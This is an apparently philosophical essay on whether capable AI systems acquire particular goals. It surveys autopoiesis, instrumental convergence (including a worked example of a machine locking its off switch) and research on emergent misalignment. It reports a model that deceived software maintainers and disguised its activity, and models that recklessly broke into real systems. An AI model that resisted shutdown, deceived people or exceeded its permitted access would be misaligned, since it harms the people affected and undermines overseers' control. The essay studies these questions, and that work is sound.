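The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis" in 1972 for a system's continual production of itself. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) quotes their definition. The components of an autopoietic system must interact to keep regenerating the network of processes that produced them, and they must make the system a distinct unit in space. Maturana and Varela contrasted this with allopoiesis, the production of something other than the system itself. A car factory is allopoietic because it makes cars rather than more factories. On their account, a program lacks this circular production because running it does not make the chips it runs on.

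Jaeger, who works at the University of Vienna, explains how the circle works in a single cell. Metabolism produces proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins fold into working shapes, and the fats assemble into membranes, but only under the right chemical conditions. Transporters in the cell's outer membrane maintain those conditions by letting nutrients in and waste out. The transporters are proteins that the cell has made. If any part of the circle stops for long, the rest stops too.

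Enactivists, who think that minds grow out of the way living bodies maintain themselves, have turned this into a test for agency. Fourie (2026) lists the three conditions of its most widely used version in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. It must have standards set by what it needs to keep existing. It must actively regulate its interactions with its environment. Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to current large language models and concluded that the models are not agents.

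### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Jaeger argues that programs can only mimic agency, and gives three differences between organisms and programs. The first is where their goals come from. Even a bacterium swims towards food because it has the goal of staying alive, which nobody gave it. A program works towards a target that people supplied, even if only indirectly, by training it on a huge amount of text.

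The second difference between living things and computers is that engineers separate a computer's software from its hardware, so that one machine can run many programs, whereas a cell has no such separation. Its genes encode the enzymes that read and copy them, and these enzymes work only after folding into shapes that the genetic code does not fully specify.

The third difference relies on the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a defined starting point and target and a fixed set of possible moves. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. Jaeger thinks a program can never leave its small world because it has no needs that would make anything relevant to it.

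He concludes that an artificial general intelligence is more likely to come from a biological laboratory than from computer science, and that an uncontrolled one escaping from its computer is "an extremely unlikely scenario". If so, biocentrism would mean that nobody could build a paperclip maximizer by programming a computer, as well as changing how people describe one.

Part of this conclusion follows from Jaeger's definition of general intelligence, which includes setting one's own goals. A program that cannot do so is not generally intelligent in his sense, however good it is at everything else. Bostrom's thesis is about skill at prediction and planning, which this part of the argument does not address.

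The rest is a prediction about what programs can do, and events have contradicted it. Jaeger expected programs to depend on people for their effects on the world. Fourie describes cybersecurity tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5, an AI model that Anthropic had developed but not yet released. The model researched the people who maintained some software, created several fake identities, and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The model has no metabolism, but it could decide whom to deceive and how, which is a problem without a fixed set of moves.

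Jaeger could still say that the goal was never the model's own. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) defend this view in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, arguing that when a machine seems to show agency, the agency belongs to the people who made it. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) considers the objection that developers grow a trained model's goals rather than write them. It replies that training only adjusts numbers on unchanging hardware to improve a score that somebody else chose, whereas an embryo builds its own body.

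These differences are real, but they concern the history of a goal. That history matters for deciding who is responsible, but it does not change which outcomes the agent works towards. People also get many of their aims from elsewhere. A woman whose parents raised her to be a surgeon may want to be one as much as anybody does.

### Whether there is a sharp line

Other recent writers doubt that living things and machines fall into two separate groups. The biologist Michael Levin (2025), in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, complains that people who insist on the difference rarely say whether by "machines" they mean those of the 20th century, today's artefacts, or anything engineers could ever build. He adds that they have trouble classifying cyborgs and other beings that are partly natural and partly engineered.

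López-Díaz and Gershenson are more sympathetic to the biological tradition. They accept a contrast like Aristotle's between purposes that come from within and from outside, but deny that this contrast alone could separate every organism from every possible machine. They say agency depends on several conditions, such as whether a system regenerates its own parts and whether it acts in anticipation of what will happen to it. Researchers could test an artificial system for each condition separately.

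Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also take a middle position. They think present AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, because these systems work within objectives that people have set. But they leave open whether future systems could have such agency. They do not think it requires consciousness, since in their view a bacterium acts purposefully without being aware of anything.

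This last point separates the debate about goals from a similar one about consciousness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that consciousness requires "skin in the game", because it serves to regulate a body that must keep itself alive. Dung replies in *Why I Am Not a Biological Naturalist*. Seth could be right about consciousness even if machines can have goals.

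Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, complains more generally in the Long Now Foundation's *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness* that some critics put words such as "agency" in quotation marks when they write about AI, and in extreme cases would do so no matter what a model did. A biocentrist can reply that agency depends on how a system is organised as well as on what it does. That position is consistent, but anyone who holds it can no longer use a system's lack of agency to predict what it will do.

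### If programs have no goals

Dan Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, is one of the few writers to use autopoiesis directly against the orthogonality thesis. He argues that only a system that produces and maintains itself is truly an agent, and that such a system's only final goal is its own existence, so the idea that it could have an arbitrary final goal "seems nonsensical". In his view, anything else has no goals of its own and only carries out its programmers' instructions.

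Either way, no machine could have paperclips as its final goal. But this gives people little protection, whichever kind of machine they build.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not maintain itself. Bruiger imagines someone giving it unlimited resources and commanding it to improve its chess by taking over the internet. He accepts that the result could be a catastrophe, but says that it would be "an insane human decision" and not Deep Blue's. He may be right about who would be to blame, but the catastrophe would be the same. According to The New Atlantis, Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take a similar view of machine minds. They are happy to accept that programs have no intentions or self-awareness, because they think AI could improve itself explosively without them.

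Bruiger also claims that a machine with no stake in its own existence would not protect itself unless someone told it to. If this were true, people could switch off a dangerous machine whenever they liked.

### Survival as a means

The usual reply to Bruiger's claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would tend to adopt some of the same instrumental goals. These include surviving, keeping their final goals unchanged, improving their abilities and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will understand that it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

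Bruiger answers that the machine would also need a second goal, to remove obstacles to the first, and that somebody would have to give it that goal. A small calculation shows why a planner doesn't need the second goal.

Suppose a machine will make 1,000 paperclips tomorrow if it is still running, and there is a 10% chance someone will switch it off tonight. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 paperclips. It could instead build a lock for the switch, which would use up enough wire for 50 paperclips but cut the risk to 1%. It could then expect 0.99 × 950 = 940.5 paperclips. A planner that picks the plan with the most expected paperclips therefore builds the lock, even though its utility function has no term for survival or obstacles. The result would be the same if the function counted saplings instead of paperclips.

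Bruiger is right about programs that only follow a fixed list of instructions, because they do not compare plans. The machine's reason to protect itself also depends on the circumstances. If the risk tonight were only 2%, it could expect to make 980 paperclips without the lock and would not build it. If its owners planned to replace it with a better machine that would make 1,200, it would have a reason to let them. A machine whose goal covered only paperclips made today would have no reason to protect itself tonight.

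Rand's indestructible robot is therefore a poor model of real machines. People can damage, switch off or retrain a real machine, and what it does can make this more or less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* points out that the thought experiment shows at most that something that couldn't be harmed would have no values, not that a non-living thing would have none. It suggests revising Rand's argument to say that anything with a function values whatever it needs to function well. Organisms function by surviving, so they would still value what keeps them alive. But a machine built to make paperclips would also value steel, electricity and its own upkeep, which is very close to what Bostrom says about such a machine.

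Real machines seem to meet part of what Rand requires, since they face the alternative of existing or not and can act on it. A biocentrist might therefore welcome the result that they have a reason to survive. But Rand also needs survival to be the ultimate goal that gives the others their point, and the machine in the example protects its switch so that it can make paperclips. If the wire ran out and its own casing were the last metal left, it would have a reason to turn itself into paperclips.

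So survival as a means does not support the biocentrists' argument. If seeking survival as a means is enough for having goals, the machine has goals, and making paperclips can be one of them. If a thing must seek survival for its own sake to have goals, then a machine that plans for years, acquires factories and locks its off switch still has none, and biocentrists are again only describing the same machine in different words.

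The stricter requirement also fits animals badly. According to the encyclopedia, animals of many species risk their lives to reproduce or to protect their young. Jaeger replies that evolution can explain most such cases by the benefit to relatives. But a bird that dies defending its nest has still pursued something other than its own survival. Even if creatures have goals only because their ancestors had to survive, it would not follow that all their goals aim at survival. Sexual desire exists because of reproduction, but people can want sex without wanting children.

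The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar problem for Rand in 1971. Someone who chooses to live might take the greatest happiness of the greatest number as their ultimate end, instead of their own survival. According to the encyclopedia, Rand's only answer is that consistently pursuing any end except survival would lead to death. Instrumental convergence undermines this answer, because an agent that must survive to achieve its end will protect itself. The paperclip maximizer might do so more carefully than most people.

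### If a machine had to keep itself alive

Some researchers want machines to be more like organisms. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes how living things set their own goals while keeping themselves working, and looks for lessons for machine design. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) sets three conditions for an artificial agent that learns language and is mortal by design. The agent's current bodily state must affect what it can perceive and do, it must take part in language with others, and its existence must be precarious, so that it has to maintain the conditions it needs to keep working.

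An artificial system that really maintained itself might have goals of its own, even by biocentric standards. Bruiger expects that such a system would gather its own information and might try to control whoever was trying to control it. If asked for coffee, it would decide for itself whether to comply.

If Bruiger is also right that such machines would have only one final goal, their own existence, the orthogonality thesis is false of them. They could not have paperclips as a final goal, however intelligent they were. But the same argument rules out human welfare as a final goal, so they would be kind to people only when kindness helped them survive.

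Bruiger's claim is probably too strong. Human beings maintain themselves, and he admits that they sometimes pursue goals contrary to their own survival, though he thinks their bodily needs still shape most of what they do. If people can care about things other than survival for their own sake, self-maintaining machines might too. Some of those machines might care about human welfare and others about paperclips.

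Ali Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, thinks self-maintaining machines are a nearer danger than superintelligence. He calls them "biodigital agents" and argues that they would not need intelligence to do harm, since smallpox and zebra mussels have spread very widely without it. He recommends engineering standards that would stop machines from drawing energy directly from their environment, and audits of energy use across digital networks to detect any agents that emerge by accident.

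## Whether training narrows the goals capable systems acquire

Present-day language models acquire their goals through training rather than from code that specifies them. Developers train a neural network to predict a huge amount of human text, then train it further to behave as they want. A naturalist can therefore grant that a paperclip maximizer is possible but argue that training would rarely produce one, because intelligent systems acquire and keep some goals much more easily than others. This argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom words it. But if the naturalist is right, a system's intelligence would be evidence about its goals.

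### Learning among other people

Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) gives a detailed reason to expect such a link. Railton describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation, such as a harm, and to respond to them appropriately. He hypothesizes that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations. If so, removing the ethical capacity would damage the system's ability to solve other problems, which would not happen if the capacity were a separate addition to a finished intelligence.

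Much of his evidence comes from infants. The people around an infant affect her more than anything else does, so she has good reason to learn to predict them. She may start by assuming that their minds are like hers, but her predictions improve once she can represent desires and beliefs that differ from her own. Ethical judgement needs the same ability. She also has to trust people before she knows whether they are reliable, because an infant who waited for proof would miss the experience that could provide it. In their second year, toddlers try to help a stranger finish a failed task without being promised a reward. By age three or four, children resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

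Railton also argues that ethical judgement draws on general abilities. Brain-imaging studies suggest that it relies on the same network that people use to remember events, imagine possible futures and work out what others are thinking. Railton finds further support in informal polls of his students. About 75% say that nobody should push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers. Between 60% and 70% say that nobody should save the five by beckoning to a man so that he walks into the trolley's path, even though this involves no pushing. Most say they would trust a roommate less for doing either. Railton suspects that they judge the act partly by predicting what sort of person would do it.

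The evidence most useful to a naturalist is about psychopaths. Railton cites research which found that they have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves, which makes it hard for them to stick to long-term plans. In their case, an ethical failing goes with a loss of the skill that Bostrom calls intelligence. But this may be because one disorder can cause several problems in a human brain, and an artificial system could have either problem without the other.

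Some people with "Machiavellian" personalities are intelligent and do well for a long time by taking advantage of others. Railton answers that exploiting a community that shares its knowledge is easier than building and sustaining one. This is a good reason to think a whole society of Machiavellians would learn slowly. The argument applies less well to a single machine, which can learn from what more cooperative people have already written.

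Learning to predict people also explains only part of what Railton wants to explain. He says an artificial system could take account of others without sharing their feelings, as long as it gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals. A system that needs accurate predictions has a reason to represent people's goals correctly, but not, for that reason alone, to give those goals any weight. Toddlers do both, perhaps because evolution prepared them to. Railton therefore suggests that designers give machines a few starting dispositions, such as curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate, and let them learn the rest by working with people. He speculates that a superintelligence would see that humans are more valuable as partners than as "fodder". Like Foot's early argument that justice benefits the just person, this gives the machine a reason to cooperate only while it gains from doing so.

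### Changing the reward

Dung points out that Railton does not claim a superintelligence would have to be moral. At most, Railton gives a reason to expect systems to acquire moral abilities by default as they become more intelligent. Dung's usual reply is that knowing about ethics is not the same as caring about it. This is a little unfair to Railton, whose definition includes responding appropriately to ethical features as well as noticing them. Dung's stronger argument is based on how engineers train AI systems.

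In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Engineers choose the reward function, which determines how much reward each result earns. They could reward a racing-game program for finishing first, finishing last or hitting as many walls as possible, and the same learning method could make it good at any of these. Dung argues that, on the deflationary account of goals, the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal, while the system's skill at earning reward corresponds to intelligence. The goal and intelligence can then vary almost independently, as with the video-game programs that circle forever, which are very good at something nobody wanted.

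Dung notes that a reward must not be too rare. A program rewarded only for finishing *Minecraft*, a game that takes thousands of correct steps, would almost never earn the reward by chance and so would have nothing to learn from. It would do better if its designers also rewarded it for exploring and finding new materials, though it might then keep exploring when that no longer helped it finish. Learning from rewards therefore makes some goals easier than others to combine with skill, but the goals it favours, like exploring, are useful but not especially moral.

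Dung also leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems whatever its reward function, and he doubts that the argument covers other kinds of training. This matters for language models, which learn to predict text before they receive any rewards, so developers apply the reward function to a system that already contains a great deal of information about human life. The system may also acquire a goal other than the reward. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* compares this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who use birth control and build monasteries.

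Researchers can test how freely a language model's traits vary by training it to do one bad thing and seeing what else changes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning to the user.

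The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested having him killed, and when another asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave answers like these 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment".

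The researchers compared the model with three others. One was trained on secure code, another was trained to stop refusing harmful requests, and the third was trained on the same insecure code, but in response to users who had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class about security. None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way. The researchers suggest that the model was learning from the apparent intentions behind the answers, since giving flawed code to a trusting beginner seems malicious in a way that giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not.

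An Aristotelian would find much of this familiar. Aristotle thought that people acquire character by practice, becoming just by doing just acts. On this view, a person who spent all day cheating customers might well become worse in other ways. Foot located moral defects in the will, so on her account the intention behind an act matters as well as the act itself.

But the model may have learned these connections from human writing. In novels, news reports and court records, people who deliberately harm those who trust them often do other bad things too. If a model has learned to predict such people, examples of malicious code could make it behave more like them in general. In 2025 work that Betley and colleagues summarise, Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside a model that they called a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became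 active on questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as a helpful assistant, so the effect does not depend on later safety training.

A naturalist could reply that human writing links these traits because they go together in people. That may be true, but the model would then have learned a fact about people, and the experiment would give no reason to expect the same links in a machine that learned from something else. If human writing had consistently described swindlers as kind, a model trained on it might have become kinder when it learned to write insecure code.

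### How broad the effect is

Fine-tuning on other kinds of data has had the same effect. In 2025, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and up to 40% of the models' answers to other questions were misaligned. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 14,927 sequences of numbers generated by a model instructed to be "evil and misaligned". They left the instructions out of the training data, but the sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model still became misaligned, most strongly when questions were formatted like the training examples.

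This sensitivity to format is a reason to be careful about saying that a model has acquired a bad character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. When the researchers rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, the effect fell by 52.5% on average. Models that were simply instructed to play an evil character showed no such relation. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete change of persona.

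This weakens the comparison with human vice, though it may still have some value. People can be inconsistent too, lying at work but not at home. But an Aristotelian vice is supposed to be a trait that is stable across many situations, and it would be odd if a man's dishonesty halved when someone described his frauds in a different format.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect more fragile than earlier work suggested. A difference in answer length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

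Breadth is hard to measure with a single score. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, using 3,202 test items about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items on the same subject as a model's training data, to avoid counting what it had been directly taught. Nearly all the datasets had a harmless version with the same questions but good answers, and models trained on these showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. Models with similar overall scores often differed in which kinds of bad behaviour had increased. So these behaviours are linked, but training does not simply move a model along a single scale from good to bad.

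Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various training schedules to find a model that learned a narrow bad task as well as other models did but behaved better elsewhere. They did not find a strong example. This fits the idea that a broad change in behaviour is easier to learn than a narrow one, although a few failed searches cannot rule out such a model.

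*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a test closer to the Aristotelian idea that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty in the original model. One method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and cut misaligned answers to 24.2%, while another raised it to 74.6% and cut them to 20.8%. Both honesty scores were higher than before the fine-tuning. Making the model more honest therefore made it better in other ways too, but over a fifth of its answers were still misaligned.

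These experiments count against the idea that developers can change each trait of a language model separately. But each experiment covers only what a few kinds of network do after a certain kind of training, so they don't count against the possibility that an intelligent machine could have any given goal. They mainly link bad traits with other bad traits, whereas the naturalist most needs a link between good traits and intelligence. Betley and colleagues found the effect almost absent in weaker models and stronger in more capable ones, so if anything, more intelligent models were easier to make broadly bad.

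### Coherent preferences and reckless agents

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested language models' preferences more directly by asking them to choose between many pairs of possible outcomes. They then checked whether a single utility function could explain each model's choices. No utility function fits a model that prefers a holiday to a car, a car to a piano and a piano to a holiday. The choices of larger and more capable models fitted a utility function better, and these models' preferences were also more alike.

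This result supports Jessica Taylor's expectation that values become more consistent as intelligence grows. It gives less support to the view that they become morally better. The paperclip maximizer's preferences are perfectly consistent, and Mazeika and colleagues found some unpleasant preferences, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries more than others. Railton's hypothesis would predict the growing resemblance between models, but the models had also learned from much the same text, which could also explain the resemblance. A model's answers about imaginary outcomes also may not match what it does when carrying out a task.

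Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined cases where the company's models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

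These models were highly capable and had learned from a vast amount of writing about harm and responsibility, but they were not correspondingly careful. This counts against any version of Railton's hypothesis on which capability automatically brings care. However, the incidents are weak evidence that the models had strange final goals, because a keen engineer who ignores a warning light to finish a job also has ordinary goals and too little caution. The false information the models received also makes it harder to judge how much they cared about real harm.

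### Practices in place of goals

Recklessness of this kind is easier to understand if the agent treats its task as a result to reach by whatever means work. In *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient, Peli Grietzer argues that human beings don't usually reason like this and that AI systems shouldn't either. Grietzer claims that rational people have practices instead of goals. A practice in this sense, such as mathematics, friendship or theatre, is a network of actions, dispositions, resources and standards that help to sustain and develop one another.

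Grietzer's main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Mathematicians value many things, such as an elegant proof, a strong theorem or a clear explanation. Tao adds that the best work belongs to a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to new ones. He also observes that work that is good in one way tends to produce more work that is good in other ways.

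Grietzer thinks it misdescribes mathematics to divide this into a final goal, such as producing the largest possible number of elegant proofs, and a useful means to it, such as a feeling for the larger story. A mathematician tries to do excellent mathematics now, and part of what makes it excellent is that it helps bring about further excellent mathematics. Similarly, part of what makes a tiger healthy is that its condition tends to keep it healthy, because its body repairs itself and it can hunt.

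The essay's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". Mathematicians promote mathematics by doing mathematics, and friends deepen a friendship by acting as friends. Scientists who follow the formula try to spread the truth by doing good research, which gives others a chance to find their mistakes, while scientists who cared only about how many people believed the truth might spread it by fraud, bribery and threats.

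The formula works only where excellent actions lead to more excellence, which Grietzer calls the "material efficacy condition". In mathematics, for example, the most excellent thing a mathematician can do as a mathematician must usually also be roughly the best for the future of the subject. An odd exception would arise if a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematical research once a leading mathematician had done some long division by hand. The long division would help mathematics enormously without being excellent.

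Grietzer extends the formula to virtues such as kindness and honesty, which apply to everything a person does. The suggested rule for an honest agent adds two scores for each action, one for how honest the action is and one for how much honesty the agent can expect from its own future actions if it takes this one. Both scores have an upper limit, which is lower for the second.

Suppose an agent scores the honesty of its present action up to a limit of 10 and the future honesty that results up to a limit of 3. A candid answer might score 9 + 1 = 10. A slightly evasive answer that lets the agent keep a job in which it can be honest for years might score 8 + 3 = 11, so the agent gives the evasive answer. An enormous fraud that would fund centuries of honest work might score 1 + 3 = 4, and no amount of additional future honesty could raise that total. An agent that maximised total honesty without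 these limits would commit the fraud if the future gain were large enough.

Grietzer acknowledges that agents of this kind can still be described as maximising a utility function, provided the function assigns value to the action itself as well as to its results. The formula for an ideal planner therefore covers them too. The function looks unnatural, but Grietzer believes that it describes a natural kind of agent.

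### What "natural" means here

Grietzer uses "natural" in a mostly technical sense. A form of reasoning is natural if it is stable and coherent, easy to learn, simple to describe, and likely to appear in different cultures or species. For AI, naturalness also depends on whether developers can reliably train systems to reason that way.

Grietzer gives a reason to expect that "promote x x-ingly" is natural in this sense. Learning tends to strengthen whatever has just succeeded. When a kind action leads to more kindness, its success strengthens the habit of acting kindly, so the means and the end reinforce each other. An agent that pursues an end by any means may strengthen habits that work against that end. Grietzer's example is a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and pays it more whenever it reports an enemy of democracy. The police learn to find enemies, and they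 may end up distorting the democracy they were meant to protect.

The essay's appendix turns this into conditions for reinforcement learning. Rewarding some kind actions must make the system kinder in new situations. The system must have kind ways to gain the resources it needs to be kind later, much as a young actor can attract good directors by acting well in small theatres, without first becoming president. It must also be able to become kinder and more capable at the same time. Once it has learned some kindness, it should be able to help build a better test of kindness for the next round of training.

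Emergent misalignment gives some support to the first condition, since the effects of narrow training in one bad practice spread to new situations. It also shows the danger, because malice spread in the way Grietzer hopes kindness will. Less encouragingly, the spread depends on the format of the examples. Only training much more capable systems could show whether kindness and capability can grow together without limit.

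### How far this is still natural goodness

Grietzer takes the idea of a practice from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, and links the view that action is part of a larger living whole to both MacIntyre and Michael Thompson. Grietzer explains why a proof is excellent by its part in the life of mathematics, just as Foot explained why deep roots are good in an oak by their part in the oak's life.

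The most important difference is that Foot's standard for a creature depends on its life form, whereas Grietzer's depends on the practice. A machine that took part in mathematics would therefore fall under the standards of mathematics even if it were not alive and did not share the human form of life. Grietzer's account therefore doesn't need step 2 of the naturalist's argument, but it also gives up Foot's reason for thinking that the standard applies to everyone of a certain kind, since a person can stop doing mathematics without being defective and a machine might never start being kind.

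A practice can also be natural in the technical sense without being good. Blood feuds fit the formula quite well, because each family avenges its dead by killing, and each killing produces people who want revenge and know how to take it. Feuds are easy to learn, have lasted for generations and have appeared in many cultures. Grietzer admits that some kinds of "anti-excellence" can also promote themselves. A naturalist needs a reason other than stability to prefer kindness to vengeance, and Foot would have found one in what human beings need. Grietzer does say that the interest in naturalness is less directly about values than in the older tradition.

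Even a good practice can be unsafe. Grietzer asks whether an AI devoted to mathematics would regard using the whole Earth for computing power as part of doing mathematics, and answers that the prospects are good but "not simple". An AI that gave excellent marriage counselling to a couple on Mars might likewise take the Earth apart to become a better counsellor. Grietzer proposes that the AI should also have the general virtues, so that it does everything kindly and honestly. This seems right, but safety then depends on the case for kindness, where the material efficacy condition is hardest to check. Cheating is usually bad mathematics, but it is less obvious that the kindest way of gathering resources is nearly as effective as a ruthless one.

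None of this rules out the paperclip maximizer. Grietzer grants that agents that simply maximize an outcome may be a natural type too. The essay mainly argues that agents with practices are another natural type, and a better one for developers to aim at.

### If selection favours intelligence itself

Taylor's obliqueness thesis says that an agent's values change as it becomes more intelligent, but it does not imply that different agents arrive at the same values. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts Taylor's point and adds that the changes have a direction. Its argument, strongly influenced by the philosopher Nick Land's writings, is about long-lived agents that compete and redesign themselves. Besides facing Taylor's problem of what counts as a paperclip, a paperclip maximizer would have to keep caring about paperclips after discovering that its goal was an accident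 of training, and to refuse changes that would make its motives more flexible. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid this effort and, according to the essay, would probably win in the end. Goals that had been instrumental would then become final ones.

The essay cites human history as evidence that simple urges change when an intelligent creature has them. For example, an urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe. But people still want food, sex and status, as the essay acknowledges, and those who have most changed the world have not all come to value intelligence above everything else.

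The disadvantage of a simple goal may also be smaller than the essay suggests. Like "paperclip", "intelligence" is not a term of basic physics, so a machine that valued intelligence would also have to decide what counted as intelligence each time its picture of the world changed. A commenter on the essay raises a different objection, that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. Huge numbers of simple programs that copied themselves quickly might similarly outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replies that ants are not competing with people to control the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

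The essay's argument depends most on whether a machine with a dull goal could gain control early and prevent further competition. The essay argues that such a machine would still need a great deal of intelligence to repair itself, watch for threats and control its own successors. That gives the machine a strong reason to become more intelligent, but a paperclip maximizer could have the same reason and still want only paperclips. The essay lists several findings that would count against its argument, such as capable models keeping exactly the goals they were trained on through major changes in how they understand the world. Emergent misalignment does little to settle the question, because it shows how further training changes a model, while the essay is about how a model might change itself by reflecting.

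Even if the argument succeeds, it does not support a naturalist who hopes that capable machines will have good goals. It has the same problem as the evolutionary standard that Millum used against Foot, because what spreads most successfully may be bad. The author acknowledges that it gives "no guarantee of human compatibility". A machine whose only goal was to become more intelligent would need energy and materials for its computers, so it could have much the same reason as the paperclip maximizer to take the Earth apart.
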